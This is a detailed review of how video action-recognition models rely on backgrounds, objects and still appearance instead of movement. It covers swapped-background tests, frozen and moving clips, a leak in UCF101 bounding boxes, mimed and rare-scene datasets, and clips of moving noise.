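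Over half of the answers on random swaps (53.7%) matched neither the person's action nor the background's class. Some of these errors may come from the editing itself, and others may be background errors that the measure misses. For example, Kinetics has separate classes for dribbling, dunking and shooting a basketball, so if a model answers "shooting basketball" because of a court taken from a "dunking" video, the answer is counted as matching neither.

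This makes a low Swap Background Error hard to interpret without the other numbers. TIN has the lowest error in the table on random swaps, at 20.8%, which is much lower than SlowFast's. This is because more of its answers matched neither the person nor the background, as it named the person's action no more often than SlowFast did. It was also the worst of the four models when person and background agreed.

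A similar scene may help the network name the person's action, because it suits that action almost as well as the original scene did, so the higher scores in that column may not come entirely from the person. Dissimilar scenes probably tend to be distinctive. For example, a class whose videos all take place on ski slopes will be far from most other classes, and a slope is also a strong cue for that class.

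### Frames, sampling and pretraining

Chung and colleagues found that models trained with fewer frames kept slightly more of their accuracy without the person. TSN kept 67.9% with eight frames, 68.3% with five and 69.4% with three. The sampling method also seemed to matter, since TSM models kept 67.5% with frames spread across the whole video and 70.3% with frames from a short stretch.

Chung and colleagues' explanation is that a model with few frames, or with frames close together in time, has less opportunity to learn how bodies move. This is plausible for TSM but can't be right for TSN, which averages its frames and never compares them. Extra frames may help TSN simply because one of them is more likely to show the person in a pose that reveals the action. The differences are small in any case, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the released models were trained with different settings.

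Pretraining on a much larger video collection had a clearer effect. For one 152-layer version of CSN, another 3D network, it raised Swap Human Accuracy from 19.5% to 25.3%, but Swap Background Error also rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.1%. The network apparently became better at recognising things in general, including people and places. Non-local modules, which let distant parts of a video exchange information, lowered Swap Background Error by 0.8 to 3.1 points in every comparison but had a mixed effect on Swap Human Accuracy.

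### Image-text models and video-language models

Chung and colleagues published their code, the cut-out people and the filled-in backgrounds, so others can run the same test on later models. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used the random swaps to test CLIP and SigLIP2. Given one frame and all 400 Kinetics labels to choose from, the models named the person's action about 4% of the time and the background's action 15% and 20% of the time, respectively.

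CLIP's error rate varied widely with the class the background came from. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP predicted that class for 89% of the videos. The next highest rates were for decorating a Christmas tree (75%), cutting pineapple (70%), ice skating (69%) and cleaning a toilet (68%). For ballet, playing the clarinet and washing feet, the rate was zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high rates to distinctive backgrounds. But three of the five worst classes are named after an object the person is working on, and HAT leaves that object in the picture, so object bias is a more accurate term for those errors than scene bias.

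Zhou and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice question so that they could include video-language models. The five options were the person's action, the background's action and three other actions chosen at random. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
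| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

InternVL3, a family of video-language models, did better than the others but still chose the answer that matched the background more often than the one that matched the person's action. Making the model almost ten times larger raised the share of correct answers by 5.4 percentage points but lowered the share of background errors by only 0.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from videos on which the smaller model had picked one of the random options. So the larger model was better at ruling out irrelevant answers, but hardly any better at choosing between the person and the background.

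InternVL3 gave more correct answers and made fewer background errors when it received more frames. This fits the idea that movement helps a model rely less on the background, although extra frames also provide more still views of the person.

### Giving the network a separate view of the person

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in Slow-Only, a 3D convolutional network, by changing its input. They trained versions from scratch on 50 Kinetics classes. One version received only the segmented person. Two others processed the original video and the segmented person in separate branches, then merged the branches partway through by adding or stacking their features.

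A "weighted" version learned a number α between −1 and 1. It multiplied the features inside the person's outline by 1 + α and those outside by 1 − α, so the network could weaken the background features or, with α = 1, remove them completely.

They then trained every version again with extra videos in which they had pasted the people onto unrelated photographs of places. Each cell of the table shows the result without these videos before the arrow and the result with them after it.

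| Input | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Swap Human Accuracy (%) | Swap Background Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 49.9 → 46.6 | 9.6 → 14.7 | 23.4 → 14.4 |
| Person only | 23.5 → 23.3 | 23.3 → 21.9 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Both, added | 52.2 → 39.7 | 12.8 → 24.3 | 20.4 → 7.7 |
| Both, stacked | 51.5 → 43.0 | 12.8 → 23.2 | 19.8 → 8.6 |
| Weighted | 52.0 → 23.9 | 12.8 → 22.5 | 19.6 → 1.9 |

With 50 classes, a model that ignored the background would name the background's class by chance about 2% of the time. The person-only network made background errors at about that rate, as expected, because it never receives the background. But it also lost more than half of its ordinary accuracy. Unfamiliarity with cut-outs can't explain the loss, because the network trained only on cut-out people. Either the cut-outs contain much less information about the label, or 25,000 training videos are too few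 to learn it from.

Using both inputs reduced background errors by up to 3.8 points and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. The reduction is modest, and adding a branch to the network might have improved accuracy anyway.

The pasted training videos had a much larger effect, most of all on the weighted network. Its three scores ended up almost the same as those of the person-only network, as one would expect if training had pushed α close to 1 and switched the background off. But all the networks that had access to the background became worse on ordinary videos, where the background is a helpful cue.

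Swapped videos are also an imperfect test of these networks because the extra training videos were made in much the same way. Part of the gain may come from training on pasted people. But the original-video network improved from 6.9% to 10.2% on unedited mimed actions, so the benefit was not confined to pasted videos.

### Asking the model to ignore the background

A video-language model can also be told what to look at. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked only what action was being performed, it gave the person's action 39.1% of the time and the action suggested by the background 51.4% of the time. Telling it to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings lowered the share of background answers to 47.0%, while telling it to judge by the background alone raised that share to only 53.0%. The model's default behaviour was therefore close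 to its behaviour when told to disregard the person.

GPT-4.1, a stronger model, then wrote 20 prompts one after another, using the scores of each prompt as feedback for the next. The best prompt reduced background errors to 41.6%, which is 9.85 percentage points lower than with the neutral question, and one of the 20 raised correct answers to 46.7%.

All 20 prompts mean roughly the same thing, but their scores fall into two groups. Ten gave background errors of about 42% to 44%, and the other ten gave 46% to 50%. Eight of the ten better prompts open with a command to ignore or disregard something, as in "Ignore where the video takes place." None of the weaker prompts do, and they tend to put the instruction at the end or phrase it as "without considering the background". It isn't obvious why these differences in wording matter so much, and the pattern may not hold for other models.

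The swap scores don't show whether a model that misses the person's action is unable to recognise it or gives the background too much weight. In this experiment, changing the prompt led the model to name the person's action in more of the videos, although the videos and the model's weights stayed the same. In those additional videos, the model must have been able to recognise the action but had given the background too much weight under the neutral question. Even with the best prompt, more than half of its answers were wrong. Because the wording affects the results, a background-bias score for a video-language model applies to the model together with a particular prompt.

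### Checks without cutting and pasting

Some recent studies avoid editing artefacts. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) used computer-generated people and rendered each action in an autumn park, a grey city plaza and a bright stadium. With this method, nothing has to be cut out or filled in, and the movement can stay exactly the same. Recognition of some actions, including golf and celebrating, varied considerably with the background. Changing the camera angle also affected accuracy, raising it for some actions and lowering it for others. This is a reason to be careful with pasted videos, where the person and the background may have been filmed from different angles.

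In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 601 real videos with nobody in them instead of erasing people from videos. One example is a snowy mountain, which video-language models sometimes described as a scene of skiing or snowboarding. For each video, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions about the action, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no", and gave credit only if both answers were right. Five earlier models scored between 7% and 34%, and the researchers' own model scored 55%.

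Random guessing would score 25% on this test, and a model that always says "yes" would score zero. Three of the five models scored below 25%, so their results may reflect a habit of agreeing with the question more than any effect of the scene. That habit is less likely to affect a separate test in which the models described the video freely. On that test, the earlier models scored 1.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for correctly reporting that no action was taking place, while the new model scored 3.5.

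The problem persists in 2026. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) show examples of video-language models trained on detailed captions describing the surroundings correctly but inventing an action to match. They argue that richer captions can make this worse, because the model also learns which actions people usually mention with which places.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, measured something similar in ten open video-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This part of their test used unedited videos, mostly of everyday activities at home. They asked the models about actions that were present and about absent actions that often occur in the same kind of room. Each question had a positive and a negative form, so that a model couldn't do well just by saying "yes". Qwen3-VL was right 88.6% of the time on present actions but only 61.3% of the time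 on absent ones, where guessing gives 50%. The best of the ten models reached 73.3% on absent actions.

Qwen3-VL was also less accurate when the absent action was more common in that kind of room, with accuracy falling from 66% for the least common actions to 49% for the most common. Among the actions common in a given room, it was better at rejecting those closely tied to the room (67%) than those common everywhere (42%), such as picking something up. A scene shortcut could explain the first result, but one would expect it to produce the reverse of the second. Chen and colleagues think the model defaults to generally likely actions and needs stronger visual evidence for specific ones. It is also possible that people in these videos did briefly pick things up and nobody labelled it, in which case some of the model's "errors" were correct answers.

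## Separating a person's movement from their appearance

A model that still recognizes an action after the background is swapped may be relying on the person's appearance rather than their movement. A swimmer pasted into a kitchen still wears a swimsuit, and a guitarist pasted onto a beach still holds a guitar.

Masking can separate a person from the background because they occupy different pixels, but it can't separate the person's movement from their appearance, because both are in the same pixels. Li and colleagues therefore compare each moving clip with a frozen copy, in which the person looks the same but nothing moves.

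### Moving, frozen and conflicting clips

Li and colleagues call the moving clips SCUBA, for "static cues in the background". They keep the person's pixels in each frame and fill the rest from a single still image:

new frame(t) = mask(t) × original frame(t) + (1 − mask(t)) × background image

The mask is 1 at every pixel belonging to the person and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask and the original frame change with time t, but the background image does not, so only the person moves.

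The background images come from three sources. Some are photographs of places from the Places365 dataset. Others were made by an image generator from prompts, such as one for a surrealist painting of a conference room. The rest are wavy stripes in random colours. A photograph of a kitchen may suggest cooking, while stripes suggest no action, so comparing the sources could show how much a misleading scene hurts performance beyond the loss of the original scene. The results are mixed. On Kinetics-400, Swin-T, a small video transformer, scored 40.8% with photographs and 44.8% with stripes, but TSM scored 40.4% with photographs and only 34.3% with stripes. Stripes may be strange enough to disrupt some networks.

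The frozen clips are called SCUFO, for "static cues in the foreground". Each repeats one random frame of a SCUBA clip for its whole length. A high score on SCUFO means the model can often name the action from the person's still appearance.

A third set puts the two kinds of cue in conflict. Li and colleagues take a SCUBA clip with a striped background and add a motionless person, cut from a video of a different action, so that the two people don't overlap. In one example, somebody swings a golf club next to a frozen tennis player. The correct label is the moving person's action.

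These sets come from 10,190 Kinetics-400 videos, 910 UCF101 videos and 256 HMDB51 videos. Unlike in HAT, the Kinetics-400 masks include both people and the most prominent object, so a guitar can stay with its player.

### Contrasted accuracy

A model can raise its SCUBA accuracy by recognising swimsuits, and a low SCUFO score could come from a model that recognises nothing. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two in a measure called contrasted accuracy, which counts a pair of clips as correct only if the model is right on the moving clip and wrong on the frozen version.

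Swin-T, trained on Kinetics-400 without any debiasing, scored 73.95% on ordinary videos, 41.74% on SCUBA and 18.17% on SCUFO. Its contrasted accuracy was 25.93%. The remaining possibilities follow by subtraction:

- Right on both clips = 41.74 − 25.93 = 15.81%
- Right on the frozen clip only = 18.17 − 15.81 = 2.36%

| | Frozen clip right | Frozen clip wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving clip right | 15.81% | 25.93% | 41.74% |
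| Moving clip wrong | 2.36% | 55.90% | 58.26% |
| Total | 18.17% | 81.83% | 100% |

Swin-T could also name the action from one still frame for 38% of the moving clips it got right (15.81 out of 41.74 percentage points). The proportion was almost the same on HMDB51, where Swin-T scored 43.93% on SCUBA and had a contrasted accuracy of 27.84%.

In the other 62%, the model relied on something missing from the frozen clip, but that may not have been movement. Swin-T received 32 frames of each moving clip, and the single frame in the frozen clip may show an archer before she raises the bow. In that case, even a network that only averages its frames could be right on the moving clip and wrong on the frozen one. The 15.81% is also ambiguous, because a model that can recognise archery either from the bow or from the way the archer draws it will be right on both clips, and contrasted accuracy will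 not reflect its ability to recognise the movement.

This second problem is greatest for strong models. The table shows four models, all from 2023 or earlier, that Li and colleagues tested on Kinetics-400 without debiasing. VideoMAE was first trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. X-CLIP and UniFormerV2 both build on CLIP. The SCUBA and SCUFO scores are averages over the three kinds of background, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

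| Model | Ordinary | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| VideoMAE | 80.0% | 52.5% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 22.7% |
| X-CLIP | 84.1% | 56.1% | 33.5% | 25.3% | 30.8% |
| UniFormerV2 | 88.1% | 69.2% | 44.4% | 27.1% | 42.2% |

UniFormerV2 scored 27 points higher than Swin-T on SCUBA but only about one point higher on contrasted accuracy. Nearly all of its advantage was on clips that it could also recognise when frozen. UniFormerV2 may therefore have been better only at recognising how people look during an action, so SCUBA alone could overstate its advantage in recognising the action itself.

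Li and colleagues conclude that UniFormerV2 has a strong static bias, which they attribute to its CLIP weights. They may be right, but the frozen clips can't establish it. A correct answer on a frozen clip shows that the model can classify that clip without movement, but not whether it uses movement when there is some. Most people would also say "archery" if they saw a frozen archer, and that wouldn't mean they ignore movement.

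A model can also raise its contrasted accuracy by failing on frozen clips, whatever the reason. In *ALBAR*, Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) trained a version of Swin-T with a penalty for correct answers on frozen clips. Its contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 rose from 27.84% to 42.29%, although its SCUBA accuracy fell slightly, from 43.93% to 42.29%, and its SCUFO accuracy dropped to zero. According to Fioresi and colleagues, the model had still learned the static cues, but it confidently gave a wrong answer when nothing moved. An improvement in contrasted accuracy therefore means little unless SCUBA accuracy also improves.

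### When appearance and movement disagree

The clips with a motionless bystander test more directly whether still appearance affects a model's answer. Swin-T scored 25.25% on the Kinetics-400 version, 19.5 points below its 44.75% on striped clips without the bystander, which are the fair comparison. The drop was about 10 points on UCF101 and 5 on HMDB51.

Some of this may be due to clutter, since a second figure could distract a model whatever that figure appears to be doing. A bystander frozen in the same action as the moving person would be a useful control. Li and colleagues partly deal with the problem by also comparing the model's scores for just the two actions shown. On this measure, Swin-T favoured the moving person's action in 73% of the Kinetics-400 clips, where guessing would give 50%, and the motionless person's action in the rest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of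 movement, because the moving golfer also holds a golf club.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* also uses its computer-generated people to test the effect of appearance alone. Figures with seven skin textures perform the same motions, with the same clothing, camera and background. One model correctly labelled a lighter-skinned figure's cartwheel, but labelled the same cartwheel by a darker-skinned figure as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art.

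All three models in the main comparison changed some of their predictions when only the skin texture changed. TC-CLIP, the most accurate on these videos, changed its predictions most often. But after correction for the number of comparisons, almost no pair of skin tones stood out from the rest. The models were therefore sensitive to appearance, but there was no clear evidence of a consistent bias involving particular skin tones. Some predictions may have been so borderline that any small change to the pixels would have changed them. Changing the colour of the figure's shirt by a similar amount would show how common such cases are.

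### Two checks that the test passed

Editing videos to make a test can destroy the action, so that a model fails even if it has learned to recognize that action, or it can leave behind some of the cue it was meant to remove. Li and colleagues checked SCUBA for both problems.

To check whether the action was still recognisable, the researchers showed the clips to paid workers and asked whether the moving parts showed a named action. Three workers answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for each clip, and the majority answer counted. About half of the questions named a wrong action, and the researchers rejected any worker who got fewer than 90% of those right. The workers recognised the correct action in 876 of 910 UCF101 clips (96%), 222 of 256 HMDB51 clips (87%) and 8,681 of 10,190 Kinetics-400 clips (85%).

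These figures show that most clips still contain the action, but they don't measure human accuracy on the models' task, because the workers confirmed or rejected one suggested action while the models chose among as many as 400. They also don't show that movement alone was enough to recognize the action. The workers were told to judge by the moving parts, but they could also see the swimsuit or the guitar.

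To check that the old background was gone, Li and colleagues trained a scene-only classifier on ordinary videos, much like the one behind the scene-bias scores. They divided its accuracy on the original test videos by its accuracy on the edited ones. A high ratio means that most of the scene information the classifier relied on is gone. For the SCUBA videos, the ratio was about 6 to 12 on HMDB51, 6 to 8 on Kinetics-400, and more than 50 on UCF101 when the new backgrounds were generated images or stripes.

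UCF101 therefore did best on both checks. It was also the version with a serious flaw.

### Snow inside the box

In their main paper, Li and colleagues describe the UCF101 cut-outs as masks of people, but in the supplement they explain that the cut-outs are bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around each person. A rectangle around a skier also contains snow. In a version of the supplement, they acknowledge that the boxes leave in some useful background, but only to explain why one training setting worked differently on UCF101.

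Fioresi and colleagues identified this as a flaw in the test. To fix it, they used a segmentation model to trace the people inside the boxes, checked every video by hand, and rebuilt the SCUBA and SCUFO clips with the tighter masks. The table compares Swin-T's results without debiasing on the original and rebuilt clips.

| | Boxes (Li and colleagues) | Tight masks (Fioresi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
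| Ordinary accuracy | 96.21% | 95.51% |
| SCUBA | 42.31% | 18.78% |
| SCUFO | 5.78% | 1.50% |
| Contrasted accuracy | 36.82% | 17.53% |

The masks probably explain most of the 23.5-point difference on SCUBA, but they may not explain all of it, because the two teams trained their networks separately. On Kinetics-400, where both teams used the original clips, their networks had similar SCUBA scores (41.74% and 42.97%). Fioresi and colleagues also report that their own debiased model scored 48.0% on the UCF101 test with boxes and 26.3% with tight masks.

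Surprisingly, the drop is mostly in contrasted accuracy, which fell by 19.3 points. The share of clips that the network classified correctly both when moving and when frozen fell by only 4.2 points, from 5.5% to 1.3%. If the boxes had only leaked a static cue such as snow, the frozen clips should have leaked it too, and the network should have done well on both.

This has several possible explanations. Snow sliding past a skier shows how fast the skier is going, which is dynamic information from the background. The box also moves and changes shape as the person does. Alternatively, the network may have used the snow as a static cue but failed to recognise anything in frozen clips because it had never trained on them. The tight masks may also have removed skis or other equipment along with the snow, in which case part of the drop isn't due to the leak. In any case, some clips counted as evidence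 of using movement under contrasted accuracy even though the network had depended on something around the person.

In hindsight, it is clear why neither check caught this. Leftover snow makes skiing easier for people to recognise, so a leak can only help a clip pass the human check. The boxes may even be part of the reason UCF101 scored highest of the three, at 96%. The scene classifier had learned from whole, ordinary frames, which look very different from a strip of snow in a frame full of stripes. Its failure shows only that this classifier could not use the leftover background, and an action network might still have been able to.

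A better check would be to blank out the person inside each box, train a new classifier on what remains, and test it on videos it has not seen. If it does better than guessing, the edited clips contain a cue that they shouldn't contain. Watching a sample of the clips would also have helped, since the snow is easy to see.

The flaw changed the scores enough to reverse the ranking of two debiasing methods. On the repaired test, the method that Fioresi and colleagues developed scores higher than the other. This is no reason to doubt that the snow was there, but it would be good to see another team repeat the comparison.

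The repair may also be incomplete. Fioresi and colleagues report that their undebiased network scores 49.36% on the clips with a motionless bystander, far above its 18.78% on SCUBA. Adding a distraction should not make the task easier. Perhaps the striped clips are much easier than the other two kinds, or the bystander clips still use boxes. The human check also needs repeating because the workers judged the clips with boxes, and people may find the tighter cut-outs harder to recognise.

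Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generalize without Bias for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition*, compared several models on the UCF101 version of SCUBA. They list X-CLIP at 24.6%, the same score Li and colleagues reported for it on the original clips with boxes and photographic backgrounds. They therefore probably used the unrepaired clips, so their scores are not comparable with those from the tight masks.

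### Clips without any appearance

Another approach is to remove the person's appearance and keep only the movement. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) does this by taking a frame of random coloured noise and moving the noise according to the optical flow of a UCF101 video. Each frame of the result looks like television static, but a moving figure appears when the clip plays.

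Their check for leaks was stricter than the one for SCUBA because they trained a new single-frame network on the edited frames themselves, so it could learn any cue that the editing had left behind. The network reached 65.6% on ordinary frames and 1.1% on noise frames, about what guessing would give with 101 classes. It scored 29.4% on pictures of the optical flow, in which outlines remain visible.

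Ilic and colleagues then tested ten people on five exercises that single-frame networks tend to confuse, including lunges, push-ups and jumping jacks. After practising on a few examples of each kind of clip, the participants scored 98.9% on ordinary videos and 89.8% on noise, so people can usually recognise these exercises from movement alone. All 11 network designs did worse on noise than on ordinary video, even after training on noise clips.

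That practice leaves open whether people already use movement when they watch ordinary videos or learned to do so for the test. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) therefore gave 22 participants only ordinary videos as examples of the same five exercises. They scored 98.9% on ordinary videos and 84.0% on the noise clips, where guessing would give 20%. When the camera is still, the noise behind a person is too, which helps the body stand out. The study therefore also tested clips made from sparse dots that disappear and reappear at random, and participants still scored 78.7%.

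Video models trained only on ordinary clips did worse than the participants on both kinds of appearance-free clip. Kumar and Giese narrowed the gap with a network that has a separate pathway for optical flow. They removed parts of this network in turn and found that the flow pathway was critical on the appearance-free clips, while the pathway for ordinary frames mainly helped on ordinary videos.

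Appearance may also keep a model from learning about movement. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) found that, among models that identify people, those trained on silhouettes reliably encoded each individual's way of moving, while those that received the person's full appearance often did not.

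## Filmed videos in which the scene does not give the action away

Editing a video can easily spoil a test, as the snow left around the UCF101 skiers shows. Unedited footage of somebody skating on a lake, or miming a violin on a street corner, has no cut edges or remnants of another background. But such footage is hard to find, so the test sets are small, and the footage often differs from the training videos in more than the scene.

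### Mimed actions

For *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as drinking, climbing a ladder and playing the violin. They searched for words like "miming" and "invisible" in several languages, then watched hours of video to find more clips. Mime artists perform in 203 of the clips. Others show party games, or soccer players celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl. About 14 clips per class are too few to train on, so the dataset is only for testing models trained on Kinetics.

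The main comparison is between a 3D convolutional network that takes ordinary frames, the same design with optical flow as input, and SIP-Net, which works from poses. SIP-Net uses a pose-estimation network to find the people in each frame and link each person's detections over time. The pose network also produces 2,048 numbers for every frame, from which it would normally estimate joint positions. SIP-Net instead applies a single convolution to the numbers from 32 consecutive frames to score the actions.

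Weinzaepfel and Rogez also marked the clips in which an object or the scene is still a clue to the action. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Input | All 713 clips | No helpful object or scene (584 clips) | Some helpful object or scene (129 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 8.4% | 4.5% | 26% |
| Optical flow | 11.5% | 8.0% | 27% |
| Pose features (SIP-Net) | 14.3% | 12.7% | 22% |

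Guessing among the 400 Kinetics labels would give an accuracy of 0.25%. The network that received ordinary frames scored 74.5% on Kinetics but lost nearly all of that accuracy on the mimes, and more than half of its correct predictions there came from the 129 clips with some context left. In one clip, somebody mimes playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth. This network predicted "massage back", presumably because the table looks like a massage table, while the optical-flow network and SIP-Net both classified the clip correctly.

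The network could do well on Kinetics without learning much about people. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez retrained it with grey boxes over everyone in the training videos, it still scored 65.7% on the ordinary test videos.

The size of the object also mattered. The network with ordinary frames scored 11.2% on mimed actions that involve no object or a small one, ahead of SIP-Net's 9.0%. On actions with a large object, it scored 6.7%, behind SIP-Net's 17.5%. Weinzaepfel and Rogez suggest that a hand hides most of a toothbrush in the training videos, so the network has to learn what the hand and face look like. An accordion is easy to see, and a network that has learned to recognise accordions can't use that cue when the accordion is imaginary. The network with ordinary frames classified none of the mimed accordion players correctly.

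However, missing context can't be the only reason for the low scores. SIP-Net works mostly from poses, yet it dropped from 32.8% on Kinetics to 14.2% on the mimes (both averaged over classes). Mime artists exaggerate, and SIP-Net scored 5.4% on their clips, compared with 17.8% on other people's. Some Kinetics classes, such as eating different kinds of food, are also nearly impossible to tell apart without the object. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained SIP-Net on just the 50 mimed classes, which left fewer labels to confuse, its accuracy rose to 25.1%.

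The correct label for a mimed action is also debatable. Something-Something has separate labels for some pretended actions, whereas in Mimetics "drinking" is the correct label for a person miming it without a drink. It would be reasonable for a model not to label this as drinking. Weinzaepfel and Rogez acknowledge the problem and think an ideal system would both name the action and recognise that it is mimed.

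They did not measure how well people recognise the actions. They kept only clips that a human observer could recognise, but whoever had searched for "miming" plus the name of an action already knew the answer. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) did measure human accuracy, though on edited videos. Its participants chose among five actions and were right on 98% of the original videos, 94% with only the body visible and 76% with only the background visible. So people can also often guess the action from the background, but they lose little accuracy without it. The networks that Chung and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy without the background than without the person. The comparison is loose, because those networks chose among 400 labels.

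A model might score well on Mimetics without using movement, since a single frame shows the mime's pose. Bahng and colleagues trained two networks on ten Kinetics classes and tested them on mimes of the same actions. A 3D network scored 18.9% and a single-frame network scored 18.4%, while guessing would give 10%. With around 14 clips in each of the ten classes, the difference between the networks is less than one clip. Anything the 3D network learned by comparing frames hardly helped it recognize the mimes.

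### Familiar actions in rare places

Another kind of filmed test keeps the action and its objects real and changes only the place. For *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) browsed the Kinetics videos of each action, thought of places that rarely occur in them, and searched YouTube for the action in those places. For example, they looked for ice skating on a clear lake and eating watermelon on a farm. They had to leave out actions that require a particular scene, such as biking through snow and jumping into a pool. The resulting dataset, ARAS (Action with RAre Scenes), has 1,038 clips in 104 classes.

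Two networks trained on Kinetics-400 were each about 17 points less accurate on ARAS than on ordinary videos. TSN fell from 70.6% to 54.1%, and SlowOnly, a 3D network, fell from 68.3% to 51.5%. On a 64-class version, TSN fell from 76.2% to 55.8%, but for that experiment Duan and colleagues had deliberately trained it on a subset of Kinetics in which scenes and actions were more closely linked than usual.

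To make this subset, they ran a place-recognition network on the Kinetics training videos and sorted each action's videos by how common their scene was. They set aside the videos with the rarest scenes as a test and trained on a sample of the rest. TSN scored 53.7% on this test, close to its ARAS score. The test has 10,236 videos, many more than ARAS, and they all come from the same source as the training set. However, no person checked the scenes, so a video may have a rare scene label because it is blurred or shot in close-up, which would make it harder for reasons unrelated to the place.

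TSN can't compare frames, yet it did slightly better on ARAS than SlowOnly. The two networks also differ in size and pretraining, so this doesn't mean that averaging frames is the better method. TSN's score shows that a model can name over half of the ARAS actions from stills. A still can show, for example, that the person on the farm is holding a watermelon. A high ARAS score is therefore evidence that a model can do without the usual scene, but not that it has learned the movement.

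Small differences in ARAS scores can also be due to chance. Duan and colleagues trained TSN ten times, found a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in its score on the 64-class version, and concluded that a difference of more than 0.8 points is significant. This threshold accounts for randomness in training but not for the choice of clips. With 640 clips and an accuracy near 56%, the standard error from the choice of clips is about 2 points. This error matters less when two models are compared on the same clips, because a clip that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

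The videos of empty places that Bae and colleagues collected are also unedited, but a model could score well on them by rarely predicting any action and still fail to recognise a skater on a lake.

### Why filmed and edited tests disagree

Li and colleagues tested the same networks on ARAS and on SCUBA, their edited videos with new backgrounds.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | ARAS | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
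| TSM | 71.1% | 57.9% | 37.4% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 60.2% | 41.7% |
| UniFormerV2 | 87.8% | 82.0% | 68.5% |

(Their figures for UniFormerV2 differ slightly between versions of the paper.)

Swin-T lost 14 points on ARAS and 32 on SCUBA. Much of the difference is probably because a rare scene is not necessarily misleading. A frozen lake is an unusual place to skate in Kinetics, but the ice is still a clue to the action. In SCUBA, the skater may appear in front of a conference room or a pattern of stripes, which gives no clue to the action and may suggest a different one.

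The editing itself also lowers scores. In the HAT tests, pasting people onto backgrounds from their own class reduced them by 7 to 13 points. If SCUBA's editing has a similar effect, it would explain roughly half of the 18-point gap between Swin-T's two scores. SCUBA also places a moving person in front of a still image. If the original camera panned to follow a runner, the edited runner stays in the middle of the picture while the background stands still, which rarely happens in real footage.

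For these reasons ARAS probably understates how much a network depends on the scene, and SCUBA probably overstates it. Even this is uncertain, because ARAS covers only 104 of the 400 classes, and those classes may be easier or harder than average. Ordinary accuracy on the same 104 classes would be a better baseline.

UniFormerV2 lost only 6 points on ARAS, much less than the others, but it made few errors to begin with. Its error rate rose from 12% to 18%, a factor of about 1.5, which is about the same as for TSM and Swin-T. Its result may also be too favourable, because Li and colleagues started from weights trained on a larger combination of Kinetics datasets, while Duan and colleagues had checked ARAS for duplicates only against the Kinetics-400 training set.

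The results of the two filmed tests differ even more from each other. Networks that score above 70% on Kinetics still classify more than half of ARAS correctly, while the network that Weinzaepfel and Rogez tested got less than a tenth of the mimes right. The most obvious difference between mimes and real actions is that the object is missing. For many Kinetics classes, the object may affect a network's predictions more than the place does.

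Edited tests are far cheaper to make than filmed ones, so it would be useful if they at least ranked models in the same order. Chung and colleagues found a strong correlation, across the models they tested, between accuracy on Mimetics and accuracy at naming the person's action after a random background swap. This makes it less likely that pasting artefacts determine how models rank on the edited test. However, a generally more accurate network would do better on both tests whatever its background bias, so the correlation doesn't show that they measure the same weakness.

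Li and colleagues found weaker agreement when they compared eight ways of training a single network, Swin-T. They ranked the eight on each test, and no two tests had a rank correlation above 0.75. For ARAS and SCUBA, the correlation calculated from their scores is 0.40. The eight ARAS scores lie within 3 points of each other, so chance could account for much of the disagreement. Edited tests may therefore be a fair substitute for filmed ones when the models differ widely, but not for choosing between debiasing methods, which is what researchers often use them for. Fioresi and colleagues reasonably test their own method on ARAS as well as on the edited tests.

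### When only the movement is left

Every filmed clip still shows a body in some pose. The noise videos that Ilic and colleagues made avoid this. They can help determine whether a network design can learn actions from movement and, separately, whether training on ordinary videos leads it to do so.

For the first question, Ilic and colleagues both trained and tested each design on the noise videos. The results below are for all 101 classes.

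| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary videos | Trained and tested on noise videos |
|---|---|---|
| MViT (transformer) | 82.9% | 39.8% |
| SlowFast | 82.9% | 55.4% |
| Fast pathway of SlowFast alone | 50.5% | 45.9% |
| X3D-M (3D convolutions) | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| E2S-X3D (X3D with optical flow added) | 85.7% | 73.9% |

All of these designs can learn a good deal from movement when there is nothing else to learn from. The Fast pathway, which processes many frames in little detail, lost the least accuracy. E2S-X3D, which Ilic and colleagues designed, did best on both kinds of video. One of its two pathways takes optical flow. When they gave both pathways ordinary frames instead, accuracy on the noise videos fell by 30.7 points, so its advantage doesn't come merely from having two pathways. On the five exercises that they also tested people on, it scored 90.8%, about as high as the people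 did, while the best existing design scored 71.5%.

Ilic and colleagues conclude that none of the existing designs develops anything like optical flow by itself. This seems too strong, because a network that names 58% of 101 actions from moving noise must represent movement in some form, even if less precisely than optical flow does.

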